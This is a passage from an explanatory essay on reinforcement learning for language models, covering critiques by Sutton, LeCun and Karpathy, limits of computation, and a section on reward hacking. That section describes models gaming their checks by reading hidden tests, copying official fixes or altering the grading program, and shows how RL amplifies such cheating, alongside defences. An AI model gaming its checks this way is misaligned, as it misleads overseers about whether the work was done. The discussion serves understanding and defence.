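Sutton takes a more radical position than supporters of the RL that companies now use. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that language models give RL a good starting point because they already get some answers right. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a language model has no goal and therefore no standard for what counts as a right action. He accepted that researchers could in principle start from human knowledge and add a more scalable method, but said that in practice they had always become attached to the human knowledge and lost to those who relied on computation.

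The experiments on language models support Patel's side for mathematics and programming, where pretraining makes RL much more effective. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves. He may be right, in which case neither side can settle the general question with scores on mathematics tests.

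Sutton also told Patel that an agent should use everything it observes to learn a model of what its actions lead to, with reward as a small but crucial part. GRPO does not learn such a model from the environment's responses, so its low information per episode is not an argument against the kind of RL Sutton wants.

Sutton held his views just as strongly in 2026, when he and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agests* quotes him as calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient". According to the summary of a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers language models about a quarter of intelligence, and both founders call synthetic data a big mistake. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must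 keep correcting its approximations.

This last point is a reasonable objection to training only in simulations. It is a weaker objection to synthetic data in general, since a machine also generated AlphaProof's hundred million proofs, which were useful because a reliable program had checked them.

#### LeCun and Karpathy

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, compared intelligence to a cake in a 2016 lecture. Self-supervised learning, which he then called unsupervised or predictive learning, was the cake itself, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry. He argued, much as Ord later did, that a reward occasionally supplies a few bits of information, whereas predicting parts of a video can supply millions of bits per example.

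In later lectures, LeCun proposed a replacement for RL. An agent would learn, mostly by observation, a world model that predicts the results of its actions. It would then plan by using this model to compare possible actions. He advised using RL only when a plan did not produce the predicted result, to correct the world model or the part that evaluates outcomes. This approach could require far fewer trials, but inaccurate predictions would lead to poor plans, and the planner may select actions because the model overestimates their value.

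Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a more practical criticism when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. He described learning from one final reward as "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model follows several wrong paths before reaching the right answer, the usual policy gradient reinforces every token, including those on the wrong paths. A person would review the solution and work out which parts had helped. Karpathy still preferred RL to the earlier approach of only imitating people, because it can find solutions that no person has shown the model.

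LeCun, Karpathy and Sutton all think that a model should learn more from an episode than its final reward. They differ most on where the rest should come from. LeCun emphasises prediction, Karpathy emphasises review, and Sutton wants the agent to learn from everything that follows its actions. Sutton does not seem to see LeCun as an opponent of learning from experience. The Chinese press interview *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he named LeCun's new company among those working on it.

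### What more computation cannot buy

More computation gives a model new experience only if it has new tasks to try. A million attempts at the same hundred problems may teach it to solve those problems very well and little else. Developers therefore need many different tasks, each with a working environment and a way to judge success.

Computation can help create tasks. IQuest Research's agents built tasks from code repositories, public documents and descriptions of occupations, and checks rejected tasks that were broken or trivial. DeepSeek can run hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once. But having more tasks does not guarantee more variety. The process still depends on material that people wrote, and a generator that lacks information about a profession is likely to leave out the problems that make that profession difficult.

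Time is another constraint. If a health assistant has to wait 30 days to learn whether its advice worked, and each update depends on results from the previous one, 100 updates will take more than eight years, even if a company tries thousands of pieces of advice in parallel. A value function can shorten the wait by predicting the eventual result from early signs, as Sutton suggested to Patel about founding a company, but it still has to be trained on some completed cases.

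Physical experience also wears out equipment, a problem that computation alone would not solve. Sutton told Chinese journalists that ordinary robots break too easily under trial and error, because their designers expected them to carry out fixed instructions. He is helping with a project in Beijing to build robots that can survive months of experimentation.

#### Rewards that a model can exploit

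A reward is only a measure of success, and a model may earn it without doing the task. This is usually called reward hacking. In a coding task, the model might find the official fix in the project's history, read hidden tests or change the program that grades its work.

RL can turn a small flaw in the reward into a large problem. Suppose that in 10,000 attempts at a hard task, a model solves it honestly 10 times and exploits a loophole 100 times. About 91% of the rewards then go to cheating, so training mostly teaches the model to cheat. A filter that catches 95% of the exploits leaves 5, which is still a third of all rewarded attempts. More RL without fixing the loophole would only make the model better at exploiting it.

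To guard against cheating, IQuest Research removes old solutions from the environment before an attempt, blocks access to forbidden files and websites during it, and examines the commands afterwards. It excludes confirmed cheating from training and uses the cases it finds to write new blocking rules. These defences probably help most against known ways of cheating, and a stronger model may find new ones.

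Supervised training can also teach a model to cheat, because a dataset of successful agent records can contain the same cheating. But that dataset is fixed, and its developer can inspect it before training. RL keeps producing new behaviour during training and rewards whatever passes the check, including new ways of exploiting it.

Grounded rewards do not remove this problem. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding an educational assistant by exam results, but such an assistant might learn to prepare students for the exam and neglect the rest of the subject. They propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward over time. This could correct failures that users notice, but part of the reward would again depend on human judgement.

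### What could replace it

Many developers could replace RL with a better source of demonstrations. A company that only wants to match an existing model can train its own model to imitate that model's answers, and may never need to run RL itself. A company trying to surpass the best model can't do this, at least for skills that no person or model can demonstrate.

Other methods could still replace the particular kind of RL now in use. A model might learn as much by reviewing a few failures as it does from thousands of attempts with GRPO, or it might use an accurate world model to rule out most bad actions before trying them. DeepSeek has already replaced one RL stage with distillation, although it still used RL to train the teacher models.

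A method could eliminate trial and error only if it reliably predicted which untested answers will work. Nobody can yet do that for hard problems, which is why proof search and program testing exist. It is more likely that models will need fewer trials and learn much more from each one. Whether people would still call this RL depends on how they define it. Sutton would probably use the name for any agent that learns from the consequences of its actions to achieve a goal, while an engineer may use it only for methods such as GRPO.
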